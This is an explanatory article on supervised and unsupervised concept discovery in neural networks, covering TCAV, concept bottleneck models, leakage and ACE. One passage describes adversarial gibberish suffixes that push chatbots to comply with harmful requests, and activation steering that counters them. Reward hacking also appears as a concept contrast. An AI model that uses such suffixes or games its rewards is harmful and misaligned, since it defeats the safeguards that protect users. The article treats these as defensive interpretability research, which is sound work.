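# Supervised and unsupervised concept discovery in neural networks

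## Concepts inside a neural network and two ways to look for them

Researchers use concept discovery to try to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of properties such as "striped", "sarcastic" or "written in French", rather than the millions or billions of numbers that make up the network. In supervised concept discovery, a person chooses a concept in advance, gathers examples of it and looks for it inside the network. In unsupervised concept discovery, an algorithm extracts recurring patterns from the network's internal numbers, and people then try to work out what they mean.

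Both approaches belong to interpretability, the effort to understand what networks learn and why they behave as they do. This effort is needed because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns.

A concept is roughly a property that an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, can have to some degree, but definitions vary. In *Concept Embedding Analysis*, a review of methods for image networks, Schwalbe (2022) counts only what people can describe in natural language, such as rainy scenes, whole persons, legs, wooden surfaces, and stripes. Barez and colleagues define a concept more broadly, as a distinct, reusable unit of information that appears across many inputs and need not have a human name. The difference matters because a supervised search needs labelled examples and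 so starts from a concept people can describe, while an unsupervised search may return patterns they can't.

### Activations and directions

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list from it, until the last layer produces an answer such as "husky, 93%". The list a layer computes for an input is called the input's activation at that layer, and each position in the list is called a neuron. An activation with *d* numbers is a point in a *d*-dimensional space, called the activation space. In a large language model, *d* is in the thousands.

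A concept direction is a vector φ in this space that represents a concept. The projection φ·*h* measures how strongly the concept shows in an activation *h*. To calculate it, one multiplies the matching entries of φ and *h* and adds up the products. The projection should be high for inputs that have the property and low for inputs that lack it.

Much of the idea's appeal comes from a 2013 finding by Mikolov and colleagues. In the word vectors a language network had learned, the step from "king" to "queen" was about the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as if a single direction represented gender. Such regularities did not always hold. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that word vectors from a system called GloVe solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

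The hypothesis in that title is the general claim that networks represent concepts as directions. The phrase is newly fashionable (Lee and colleagues counted 2 new papers that used it in 2022 and 447 in 2025), and people mean several things by it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) lists three. A simple classifier can read the concept off the activations; moving the activations along the direction pushes the model's output the expected way; and the activation as a whole is a sum of such directions,

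*h* ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …,

where each α gives the strength of one concept in that input. On this last view a single activation lies more or less far along thousands of directions at once, as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes it. For a property that comes in degrees, such as brightness, α has an obvious meaning. A dog cannot be slightly a husky, though, and there α is closer to how much evidence for "husky" the input provides.

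The strong version of the hypothesis, that every concept a network uses has a direction, faces clear counterexamples. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which matches the way the week repeats. Lee and colleagues list others, including a spiral for the numbers in two-digit addition. The weak version, that some concepts have directions, is almost impossible to refute because a counterexample shows only that one particular concept lacks a direction. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to tie each claim to one model, one layer, one concept and one set of data.

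The result of a search can depend heavily on which concept the researcher chooses to look for. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear classifiers trained on its activations to tell black stones from white were only 62% to 75% accurate, but those trained to tell "my" stones from "yours" reached 99%. A researcher who had stopped after the first attempt would have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

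### Why single neurons mislead

Some early researchers read networks one neuron at a time, which is simpler than looking for directions. But many neurons respond strongly to several things that people see as unrelated. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Barez and colleagues add the causal condition that altering the neuron must also change the network's behaviour with respect to each of the unrelated concepts.

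The usual explanation is superposition, which Elhage and colleagues set out in 2022. A network in superposition encodes more concepts than its activation space has dimensions, so the concepts have to share neurons.

A layer with two neurons can represent three concepts (snow, pointed ears and a collar) as directions 120 degrees apart: snow at (1, 0), ears at (−0.5, 0.87) and collar at (−0.5, −0.87). A photograph with only snow has the activation (1, 0). Its projection is 1 on snow and −0.5 on each of the others, so the rule "present if above zero" gives the right answer. If the photograph also has pointed ears, the activation becomes (0.5, 0.87), with projections of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the rule still works. With all three concepts present, the directions cancel to (0, 0), the same activation as for a photograph with none of them. Superposition therefore loses little information as long as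 few concepts occur at once. The first neuron is hard to interpret on its own because it rises with snow and falls with ears and collars.

Real activation spaces have many dimensions, so even random directions in them are nearly at right angles to each other. A layer can therefore hold many more directions than it has neurons, with little interference between any two.

Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues cite Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own, so polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. Whether or not superposition causes them, they are a good reason to look at directions rather than neurons. The sparse autoencoder, the best-known tool for finding directions without labels, is based on that reasoning.

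### Huskies, wolves and snow

In an invented example, a company trains a network to tell huskies from wolves in photographs. Most of the wolves in the training photographs stand in snow and most of the huskies do not, so the network learns to tell them apart partly by the snow. It does well on test photographs of the same sort. An engineer wants to know what the network uses to distinguish the two animals.

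She starts with a supervised method. Pointed ears seem a likely candidate, so she gathers photographs with and without them, runs the photographs through the network and records the activations at one layer. She then trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts her label from the activation. The probe does well and gives her a direction for pointed ears, usually called a concept activation vector. She can do the same for tails and muzzles, but none of these results will lead her to the snow, because she never labelled it.

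In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) warn that a user may test several concepts that are mildly related to a prediction and still miss the critical one. In their extreme example, a model's inputs are *m* independent coin tosses, and its output depends on whether the number of heads is odd. Someone who knows every toss but one can still only guess the output.

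An unsupervised method starts from photographs without concept labels and returns a list of directions, say four thousand. Snowy photographs might score high on direction 2,317, but that direction has no name, and nothing distinguishes it from the others in the list. To identify the concept, an engineer has to look at the highest-scoring photographs and notice what they share. If most of them also show wolves, she may well mislabel the direction "wolf". If she had already thought of snow, a labelled test would have been quicker.

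The two approaches differ in what they require and what they produce. Supervised discovery takes a network, a user-defined concept and inputs that people have labelled for that concept. According to Schwalbe, the labels may be a yes or no, an outline of where the concept appears in an image, or a number on a scale. Supervised discovery produces a measure of how well the activations predict the label and, usually, a direction. Unsupervised discovery takes a network and inputs without concept labels, and returns a list of extracted concepts with the strength of each on every input. People may name these concepts afterwards.

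"Unsupervised" here means only that a method does not use concept labels. In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) discuss networks that people build around concepts from the start, with concept bottleneck models as the standard example. They call such a network unsupervised if it learns its concepts without concept labels, even when it uses labels for its main task. They say that concept labels give people control over the concepts, and therefore grounds for trust, but take a lot of human effort. Methods without these labels scale easily, but users have to figure out what the concepts are. Sinha and Zhang also say that most real methods fall somewhere between fully supervised and fully unsupervised.

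### Reading, using and understanding

Once the engineer has a direction, however she found it, she can ask whether the concept can be read from the activations, whether the network uses it, and whether a person can understand it. People often confuse these questions, but a yes to one does not answer the others.

The gap between reading and using a concept is the better known of the two. Lee and colleagues distinguish the formation of a representation (the step from input to activation) from its use (the step from activation to output), and criticize the literature for conflating them. The husky network's activations may well encode whether a photograph was taken in the evening, because overall brightness survives the early layers. A probe for "evening" would then succeed, but that would not show that the answer "husky" or "wolf" depends on the time of day. To show that, the engineer would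 have to alter the representation of evening inside the network and check whether the output changes. If it does, "evening" is a used concept.

Other researchers have found a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues caution that, even though this steering works, the model may also represent refusal in other places or forms.

An explanation can make perfect sense to a reader and have little to do with what the network learned. In her talk *Alignment and Interpretability* (2023), Been Kim, a Google DeepMind researcher who has worked on both supervised and unsupervised concept discovery, describes a 2018 test of saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly matter to a prediction. She and her colleagues randomised a trained network's weights, which made its predictions meaningless, and compared the maps from before and after.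 The maps were virtually indistinguishable, though people had found such maps intelligible for years. Saliency maps are not a concept method, but explanations based on concepts can mislead in the same way.

In supervised methods, the engineer starts with a concept she already understands and tests whether the activations encode it. She also has to check that the probe detects that concept and not something correlated with it. If most of her photographs of pointed ears were taken outdoors, for example, the probe may have learned to detect outdoor scenes. Unsupervised methods extract concepts from the activations themselves, so the engineer knows that something is there to read, but she still has to work out what it means. With either method, she also has to establish whether the network uses the concept.

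### Human concepts and machine concepts

Kim pictures the third question as two overlapping spaces, one for what humans have a representation of and one for what machines do. She described them in a 2022 keynote, which AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) reports, and calls them H and M in her later work. The overlap holds the concepts that both have, the rest of H holds those that only humans have, and the rest of M holds those that only machines have. Her usual example for the machine-only region is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which commentators found very strange and which turned the course of the game.

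A supervised search starts from concepts in H. It can confirm that a concept lies in the overlap, or fail to find it, but it cannot discover concepts in the machine-only region. An unsupervised search starts from M and can in principle find any concept there, but a person reporting the result must describe it in words that come from H.

The snow belongs in the overlap because everyone has the concept, even though the engineer did not think of it. A longer list of user-defined concepts would have caught it. Move 37 needs a different remedy, because people cannot list a concept they lack. Kim expects the unwelcome surprises from machines to come mostly from the machine-only region, but the husky case suggests that many could come from the overlap too.

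The overlap may also be less exact than it looks. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI using our Existing Vocabulary*, expect that even concepts humans and machines seem to share will turn out to differ when examined carefully. One of their examples is the "sentiment neuron" that OpenAI described in 2017, a single neuron whose activation tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. "Sentiment" is a reasonable label, but researchers like to find human-looking things in networks, and a familiar word can lead them to stop investigating. Hewitt and colleagues would therefore write *sentiment* with a subscript M, as a reminder that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one in ways that are still unknown. The overlap can also grow as people learn concepts from machines. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge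 Gap*, extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

Researchers disagree about which approach does better at which task, and in particular whether unsupervised methods are useful when people already know what they are looking for. They also disagree about whether the concepts found by either approach are ones the network uses or only ones that happen to be readable from its activations. A third dispute is over how much H and M differ. Hewitt and colleagues assume that the difference is substantial and expect it to grow as machines surpass people. They reject the opposing view that the gap will close by itself as models get larger. To settle this dispute, someone would have to measure the distance between the two sets of concepts, even though people have direct access to only one of them.

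## The case for concepts defined by the user

A doctor who uses a network to grade eye scans may want to know whether it uses the small aneurysms that she looks for. An auditor may ask whether a hiring model responds to gender, and a regulator whether a chatbot represents a request as harmful before it answers. All three have a concept in mind before they look at the network. An unsupervised method would give them a list of unnamed directions to search, and if they did not find their concept, they could not tell whether the network lacked it or the method had missed it.

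The case for user-defined concepts starts with people who already have a concept in mind, such as a doctor who wants to know whether a network relies on aneurysms when it makes a diagnosis. Supporters add that labels let users check the result. If a probe for aneurysms also works on labelled scans left out of its training, the doctor has some evidence that its direction represents aneurysms. Supporters also point out that someone who knows where a network represents a concept can try to correct it there. With TCAV, the best-known method, the doctor can test whether the network relies on aneurysms and check the probe, but she can't correct the network.

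### TCAV step by step

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. They wanted people who know little about machine learning to be able to use it on a trained network without retraining. Users can test any concept they have examples of, even if it wasn't part of the network's training labels.

The engineer with the husky network can use TCAV as soon as it occurs to her to test snow.

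1. She collects photographs with snow in them, and a batch of random photographs for comparison. Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30 pictures of a concept from a search engine.
2. As she did for pointed ears, she trains a linear probe on the activations at one layer to separate the two sets. The probe draws a flat boundary through the activation space. The vector at right angles to the boundary, pointing to the snowy side, is the CAV, and she scales it to length 1.
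3. For each wolf photograph, she works out whether the network's score for "wolf" would rise or fall if the activation moved a tiny distance along the CAV.
4. She counts the wolf photographs for which it would rise. Their share of all the wolf photographs is the TCAV score.
5. She repeats the procedure with fresh batches of random photographs to see whether the score holds up.

The third step uses a derivative. If *f*(*x*) is the activation for photograph *x*, *h* is the function that turns this activation into the wolf score, and *v* is the CAV, then the sensitivity of the photograph to the concept is

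*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*.

The gradient ∇*h* lists how fast the wolf score rises with each neuron's activation. In a layer with two neurons, let *v* be (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with the gradient (2, −1) has a positive sensitivity, 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so it counts towards the concept's score. A photograph with the gradient (0.5, −1) has a negative sensitivity, 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5, so it does not count.

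TCAV counts the signs of the sensitivities and ignores their sizes, so a high score can be misleading. Suppose the engineer has 100 wolf photographs, of which 90 have a sensitivity of 0.01 and the other ten a sensitivity of −2. The TCAV score is 90/100 = 0.9, but the average sensitivity is (90 × 0.01 − 10 × 2)/100, or about −0.19, so on average a small step towards snow lowers the wolf score. The TCAV score would also be 0.9 if the 90 positive sensitivities were 5 instead of 0.01, so it does not mean that snow accounts for 90% of the wolf score. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that one could use a measure that includes the sizes. A high score also does not rule out a more important concept that nobody tested, a problem that Yeh and colleagues address with a "completeness score" for whole sets of concepts.

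The last step is needed because any two sets of photographs, even random ones, will produce a CAV. Kim and colleagues typically train 500 CAVs for a concept, each against a different random batch, and test whether the resulting TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5, roughly the score expected from a direction unrelated to the class. In one layer of an image network, "dotted" scored high for zebras, but that result failed the test. "Striped" was the most important texture wherever the results passed.

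In two widely used image networks, Kim and colleagues found that "red" mattered for fire engines, as one would hope, and that "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", although nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender. An auditor would want to know about such an association and could test for it directly.

In their medical case, a network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe). For grade 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs that doctors use. For grade 1, it also gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that usually indicates a higher grade, which may explain why the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give those aneurysms less weight at grade 1.

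### The caption experiment

Nobody knows the right explanation for an ordinary network's behavior, so it is hard to say whether TCAV finds it. Kim and colleagues therefore built a case where they could determine the right explanation. They took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, wrote a caption in each picture, and trained four networks on versions of the data with different proportions of wrong captions. A network could learn to rely on the object, the caption or both. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. If a network still did well, it had been using the object.

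All four networks relied mainly on the object for cabs, but what they relied on for cucumbers depended on how reliable the captions had been. The TCAV scores for "object" and "caption" followed this pattern closely.

Saliency maps did much worse. Fifty people recruited online looked at maps for two of the networks and rated how important the object and the caption were. They got the right answer only 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

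Yeh and colleagues, including Kim, later wrote that users were almost always right when they had TCAV scores instead. The original paper describes no such test with people, but compares the TCAV scores themselves with the known answer. The comparison with saliency maps also favors TCAV, because the experimenters knew the two candidate concepts in advance and could give the method examples of both. A person reading a saliency map has to work out from scattered bright pixels what a TCAV score gives as a number. Supporters would reply that knowing the candidates in advance is part of their case, since doctors and auditors often know them too.

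### Building the concepts into the network

The doctor who wanted to reduce the weight a network gives to an aneurysm needs a network that allows this adjustment. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) proposed training networks to allow it from the start. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, *g*, takes the input and predicts a score for each concept on a list, such as "bone spurs" or "narrow joint space" in a knee x-ray. The second, *f*, receives only these scores and predicts the answer, such as the severity of arthritis.

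One can train the two parts separately or together. Joint training minimises

*L*(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ Σⱼ *L*ⱼ(*g*ⱼ(*x*), *c*ⱼ),

added up over the training examples. The left-hand term is the error in the final answer, where *y* is the correct answer. The sum is the error in the concept scores, where *c*ⱼ is the correct label for concept *j*. The number λ sets how much the concept errors matter. When λ is close to zero, training puts whatever helps the answer into the bottleneck, and the names of the concepts mean little.

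Koh and colleagues found little sign that forcing everything through a short list of concepts made the model less accurate on the knee x-rays, where they used ten concepts. On a severity scale from 0 to 3, the typical error (the root mean square) was 0.418 for the joint bottleneck and 0.441 for an ordinary network. In a task with 200 bird species and 112 attributes such as wing colour, the joint bottleneck misidentified 19.9% of the birds and the ordinary network 17.5%. Separate training raised the bottleneck's error rate to about 24%. These networks are small and old, but the design has stayed much the same.

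Correcting a concept by hand is simple. Suppose a network that distinguishes huskies from wolves has a bottleneck with two concepts, long muzzle and curled tail. Its wolf score is 1 + muzzle − 3 × curled tail, and a score above zero means "wolf". For a husky whose tail is partly hidden, the network predicts 0.5 for long muzzle and 0.1 for curled tail. The score is 1 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, so the network wrongly answers "wolf". If a person who can see that the tail is curled sets that value to 1, the score drops to −1.5 and the answer becomes "husky".

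When Koh and colleagues replaced two of the predicted concepts in the x-ray model with the true values, the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. They simulated these corrections with the dataset's labels, but real radiologists would make mistakes. The benefit also depended on λ. With λ set to 0.01, putting in the true concepts made an x-ray model's predictions slightly worse, because the bottleneck scores didn't match the concepts well enough.

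One of their tests resembles the example of the wolves in the snow. Koh and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted each species onto its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network got 62.7% of the birds wrong and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Several species share an attribute such as a black wing, so the attribute appears against several backgrounds and the bottleneck is less likely to confuse it with any of them. An error rate of 48% is still high, and Koh and colleagues do not expect every list of concepts to help.

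In the same study, probes trained afterwards on ordinary networks got 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottlenecks. Someone who knows the important concepts before training is therefore better off building them in. But most people who want to examine a large language model have no say in how a company trains it, so they have to search for their concepts afterwards.

### From a sentence to a direction

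In language models, that search now takes much less work, because another language model can write the examples. Chen and colleagues (2025) automatically generated prompts to bring out opposing character traits in a model, then used them to find directions for those traits, called persona vectors. *From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to 1,036 concepts related to AI safety.

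Each of their concepts starts as a sentence or two that contrasts it with an opposite. For "genuine goal pursuit", the opposite is reward hacking, and the description says that one agent works towards the intended goal while another finds a way to get the credit without achieving it. Two language models then write pairs of stories from a shared setup, one story for each side. Varying the language, genre and setup gives 1,000 stories per side for each concept. Scherbakov and colleagues run the stories through the model they want to study, average the activations on each side and subtract:

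*v* = (mean activation on the concept stories) − (mean activation on the opposite stories).

The stories for all the concepts cost about $500, or 48 cents per concept.

The choice of opposite is part of a concept's definition. Scherbakov and colleagues stress that the same word can produce a different direction when contrasted with a different opposite. "Honesty" as opposed to "deception" would be a different concept from "honesty" as opposed to "tact". This isn't a problem for a supervised method, because the user has to decide what she means anyway.

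The experiments used six models of 8 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. AUROC measured how well the directions separated held-out stories. It is the chance that a random concept story scores higher than a random opposite one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The median was between 0.81 and 0.93 with eight stories per side, and at least 0.985 with 128. It stayed above 0.99 on a held-out language, genre or story-writing model.

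The next test used real chats and web pages. For each concept, a language model judged whether marked passages in the texts with the most extreme projections expressed it. Every concept had at least one confirmed example in each of the three model families, and nearly all had 16 or more. However, one clear example among the 128 top candidates is an easy standard to meet, and the concepts closest to security work, such as memory errors in code, did worst.

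The directions can also be used to correct a model's behaviour. Some attacks on chatbots add a string of apparent gibberish, chosen to make the model comply, to a harmful request. Scherbakov and colleagues found that these strings moved the activations towards concepts such as "harmful-content generation". When they pushed the activations of one model, Qwen3-8B, in the opposite direction, its average score for harmful compliance fell from 0.527 to 0.079. Pushing along random directions lowered the score only to 0.377, so most of the effect came from the choice of directions. The intervention hardly ever made the model refuse harmless requests. In a Llama model, the same treatment reduced the score only from 0.340 to 0.201.

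*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an even simpler recipe that needs only a word. The researchers give the model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, record the activation at the end of the prompt, and subtract the average activation for 100 unrelated nouns. They used this method for 500 concepts. According to the essay *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), Anthropic researchers reported using synthetic stories to find 171 emotion concepts in a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The essay acknowledges that these representations influence the output but expresses doubt that they do what emotions do in animals. Finding a direction for "desperation" does not establish how much of the human concept it captures.

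People who want a detector rather than an explanation don't have to represent a concept as a single direction. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) combine nonlinear probes from all layers of a model, which can take as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept. On one test for made-up facts, their detector on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was 93.8% accurate. GPT-4o, a much stronger model, was 65.2% accurate when simply asked to judge the text. The detector had the advantage of training on labelled examples from the same benchmark, but a regulator with a few hundred labelled cases would have that advantage too.

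### The choice of examples and concepts

The most damaging criticism of these methods came from people who ran them as intended. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested TCAV, concept bottlenecks and two related methods on image networks. (This is Sunnie Kim, not Been Kim.)

They first varied the probe dataset, the labelled images from which a method learns its concepts, by explaining the same scene classifier with two standard datasets. A simple method that predicts the network's answer from the labelled concepts explained "hockey arena" by grandstands, goals and an ice rink with one dataset, and by playthings and roads with the other. For TCAV, they compared the two CAVs learned for each of 32 concepts. The cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, averaged about 0.08,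 even though both CAVs recognised the concept reasonably well in their own dataset.

So a probe can pass the held-out check and still give a direction that depends on where the photographs came from. This weakens one of the main arguments for labels. The check shows that the direction separates these examples, but many directions may do that.

Ramaswamy and colleagues themselves suggest using a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. They admit that there are few labelled datasets to choose from, but a hospital examining its own network could label its own scans. More examples may also help. Scherbakov and colleagues saw the same mismatch with eight stories per side. The directions classified well, but two independent versions had a cosine similarity below 0.5. With 500 stories per side, the similarity was above 0.99. However, those stories all came from the same collection,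 so adding more would not necessarily correct for differences between collections.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the concepts in an explanation are often harder to learn than the answer they explain. They measured how well a simple classifier finds the right images for each concept or scene, adjusted for how rare those images are. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, "toilet" 39.9% and "shower" 18.8%. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in the dataset and 37.5% for the scenes. If a network recognises bathrooms by first recognising toilets and showers, these should be easier to learn than "bathroom". An explanation of "bathroom" in terms of "shower" may therefore reflect only that the two occur together.

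Some researchers recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. This is sensible, but it leaves users fewer concepts, and a doctor cannot drop a sign of disease because it is hard for a network to learn. Concept bottleneck models partly solve this problem because they are trained on the concepts directly. Koh and colleagues' model predicted most bird attributes correctly, though they had cleaned up the labels by assuming that all birds of a species look alike.

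The last problem was that people often missed concepts that were present. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave 125 people explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and asked them to mark which ones were present in a picture. People found 71.7% of those present when there were 8 concepts and 56.8% when there were 32. They then had to guess which of four answers the network had given. They were right about 64% of the time however many concepts they had. When they saw only example pictures, they were right 60% of the time and took less time to answer.

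The researchers derive an upper limit of 32 concepts from this. The evidence for that number is thin, because nobody in the experiment had to work with more than 32, and accuracy did not fall between 8 and 32. The limit comes mostly from a separate question about preferences, in which 82% chose explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. The small advantage over example pictures seems to me the more serious result for concept explanations. Supporters can still say that the doctor with one question about aneurysms never sees a list of 32 concepts, and that a researcher with 1,036 directions can choose to report only the few that change most.

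### Leakage

A concept bottleneck's answer can depend on more than the listed concepts, although the design seems to rule this out. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed this with a bottleneck trained to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The training and test data contained no fours or fives, so both concepts were false for every picture. A model using only those concepts would have been right half the time, but this one was right 69% of the time.

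The explanation is that a bottleneck usually passes on a graded score, such as a 3% chance that the digit is a four, rather than a plain no. A nine might get 3% and a zero 0.1%, because a nine looks more like a four. The second stage can learn to use such differences. Researchers call this concept leakage. It happened even though Mahinpei and colleagues had trained the concept stage first, without reference to odd and even. If such a model relied on "tremor", a doctor could not conclude that tremor itself was informative.

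One remedy is to round every score to yes or no before passing it on, which makes a hard bottleneck. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that this brought accuracy back down to about 50% on data where the concepts were deliberately uninformative. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) says that hard bottlenecks cannot leak by definition. Mahinpei and colleagues are less sure, because they found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together reveal more about a picture than one would expect. Rounding removes the fine differences in each score, but enough yes-or-no values together can still describe the picture.

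*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) proposes dropping the second stage. The class label supervises the concepts directly, and the concepts form a hierarchy in which each visible feature, such as a tail, has several more detailed descriptions under it. The researchers report that this method removes the leakage and keeps accuracy comparable to that of an ordinary network.

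Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that trying to build a leak-proof bottleneck is a mistake. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If "scales" is missing from the list, a strict bottleneck will be bad at recognising reptiles, and people will not use it. He would rather let the missing information through and keep it from interfering with corrections, so he adds a training penalty for answers that are still wrong after every listed concept is set to its true value.

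He tried this on the bird task with only 22 concepts and 500 extra unlabeled neurons. The model was 73.3% accurate, against 47.6% for a strict bottleneck, and correcting its concepts still improved its answers. It predicted the concepts almost as well as the strict model did. For each species, about four of the five heaviest weights were on the same concepts as in the strict model.

This is a good answer for the doctor, who wants accurate grades and a way to correct them, but I don't think it is much use to the auditor. If she wants to establish that a model does not use gender or snow, 500 unlabelled neurons are where she would expect to find them. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but regards them as a problem of neural networks in general. That is fair as a defence of leakage, but it means giving up the guarantee that made bottlenecks attractive to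 auditors.

### The cost of labels

Koh and colleagues list the need for annotated concepts as a drawback of their method. But with x-rays, a bottleneck model needed only about a quarter of the data to match an ordinary network, so labeling concepts may be worthwhile where new patients are harder to find than a doctor's time.

A more radical answer is the "label-free" bottleneck, in which a language model writes the list of concepts and a second model, trained on images and text, scores each picture for them. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that these bottlenecks still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that their lists are incomplete. They also work only for concepts that people can put into words, and only in fields that the labelling models handle well, which may not include rare eye diseases.

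Automatic labels also weaken the check that made supervision attractive. When one language model writes the stories and another judges the results, as in Scherbakov and colleagues' work, agreement between them shows that the direction matches how language models use the word "deception". A regulator may use the word more narrowly. She can check whether the direction fits her meaning by labelling a few dozen real cases herself and testing it on those, which is far less work than labelling a whole training set.

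The choice of concepts is harder to delegate to a language model. If asked how to tell a husky from a wolf, the model would probably give good answers, such as the ears, muzzle, tail and eye colour. But it might well omit snow, because snow is not a difference between the animals, even if a classifier relies on snow in the background to tell them apart.

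## The case for extracting concepts from the model

The engineer with the husky network missed the snow because she never thought to test for it. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) make this risk their main argument for extraction. Methods such as TCAV test only the concepts a user chooses, they write, and because the possible concepts are unlimited, people may choose the wrong ones. Been Kim, who had led the work on TCAV, co-wrote the paper.

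Testing a fixed list of concepts also tends to confirm what the tester already believes. An auditor who suspects that a hiring model responds to gender will test for gender, and if the score is high, she has little reason to look for another explanation.

Because extraction needs no labelled examples, it can return thousands or even millions of concepts, including ones no one would have thought to label.

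The concepts it finds can be useful even if they are familiar. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it beforehand as the answer to her question. Snow was unknown to the engineer in this sense, just as a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it makes people click on headlines.

### Jerseys and basketballs

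Ghorbani and colleagues' method, Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), starts with about 50 photographs from a single class, such as "basketball". It cuts each photograph into pieces at three resolutions, so that some pieces contain only a texture and others a whole object. It stretches every piece to the size of a full photograph, runs it through the network and records the activation at a late layer. ACE groups pieces with similar activations into clusters and discards the outliers. Each cluster is an extracted concept. Finally, ACE calculates a TCAV score for each cluster, using its pieces as the examples that a person would otherwise have to collect.

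Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 classes in a widely used image network. Many of the results were unsurprising. For police vans, the word "Police" on the side mattered, but the asphalt did not. For basketball, however, the most important concept was the players' jerseys rather than the ball. The researchers checked 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48. This is a real example of the same problem as the wolves in the snow, and ACE found it without anyone suggesting jerseys.

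In a test of whether people could make sense of ACE's clusters, thirty participants looked at sets of six images and picked the one that did not belong. They were right 99% of the time with ACE's concepts and 97% with concepts that people had labelled by hand. Participants agreed much less reliably on what to call the clusters. When asked in another test to describe a cluster in one word, an average of only 56% gave the most common word or a synonym.

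The concepts also had a large effect on the network's answers. Removing the five most important ones from photographs the network had classified correctly made it misclassify more than 80% of them. In another test, the researchers pasted pieces from a class's top four concepts at random onto a blank background. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still chose the right class from 1,000 possible classes more than 80% of the time.

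### One equation and four constraints

ACE looks like a special-purpose procedure, but Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that it solves the same problem as several later methods. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, write the problem in nearly the same way. Let *A* be a table of activations with one row per input. An extraction method looks for two other tables, *Z* and *D*, such that

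*A* ≈ *ZD*.

Each row of the dictionary *D* is an atom, a direction that may stand for a concept. The codes in *Z* give the amount of each atom in each input. The product *ZD* approximates every activation as a weighted sum of atoms. The method chooses *Z* and *D* to minimize the sum of squared differences between the entries of *A* and *ZD*.

This problem has infinitely many equally good solutions unless a method adds another rule, because one can rotate the atoms and change the codes to compensate. The methods differ mainly in the rule they add, and this choice strongly affects which concepts they find.

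In ACE, each row of *Z* contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so each piece of a photograph belongs to exactly one cluster, and the cluster's centre represents it. This is easy to understand, but a piece that shows both snow and an ear must be assigned to one or the other, unless the combination has its own cluster.

Another rule is that the atoms must be at right angles to each other. The usual way to find such atoms is principal component analysis (PCA). It starts with the direction in which the activations vary most, then takes the direction at right angles to it that covers most of the remaining variation, and so on. PCA reconstructs activations better than any other method with the same number of atoms. However, it may overlook a concept that is present in every input, such as a dog's head that appears in every photograph, because the concept contributes little to the variation. PCA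 also allows negative codes, which are hard to interpret, such as minus two units of "snow" in a photograph.

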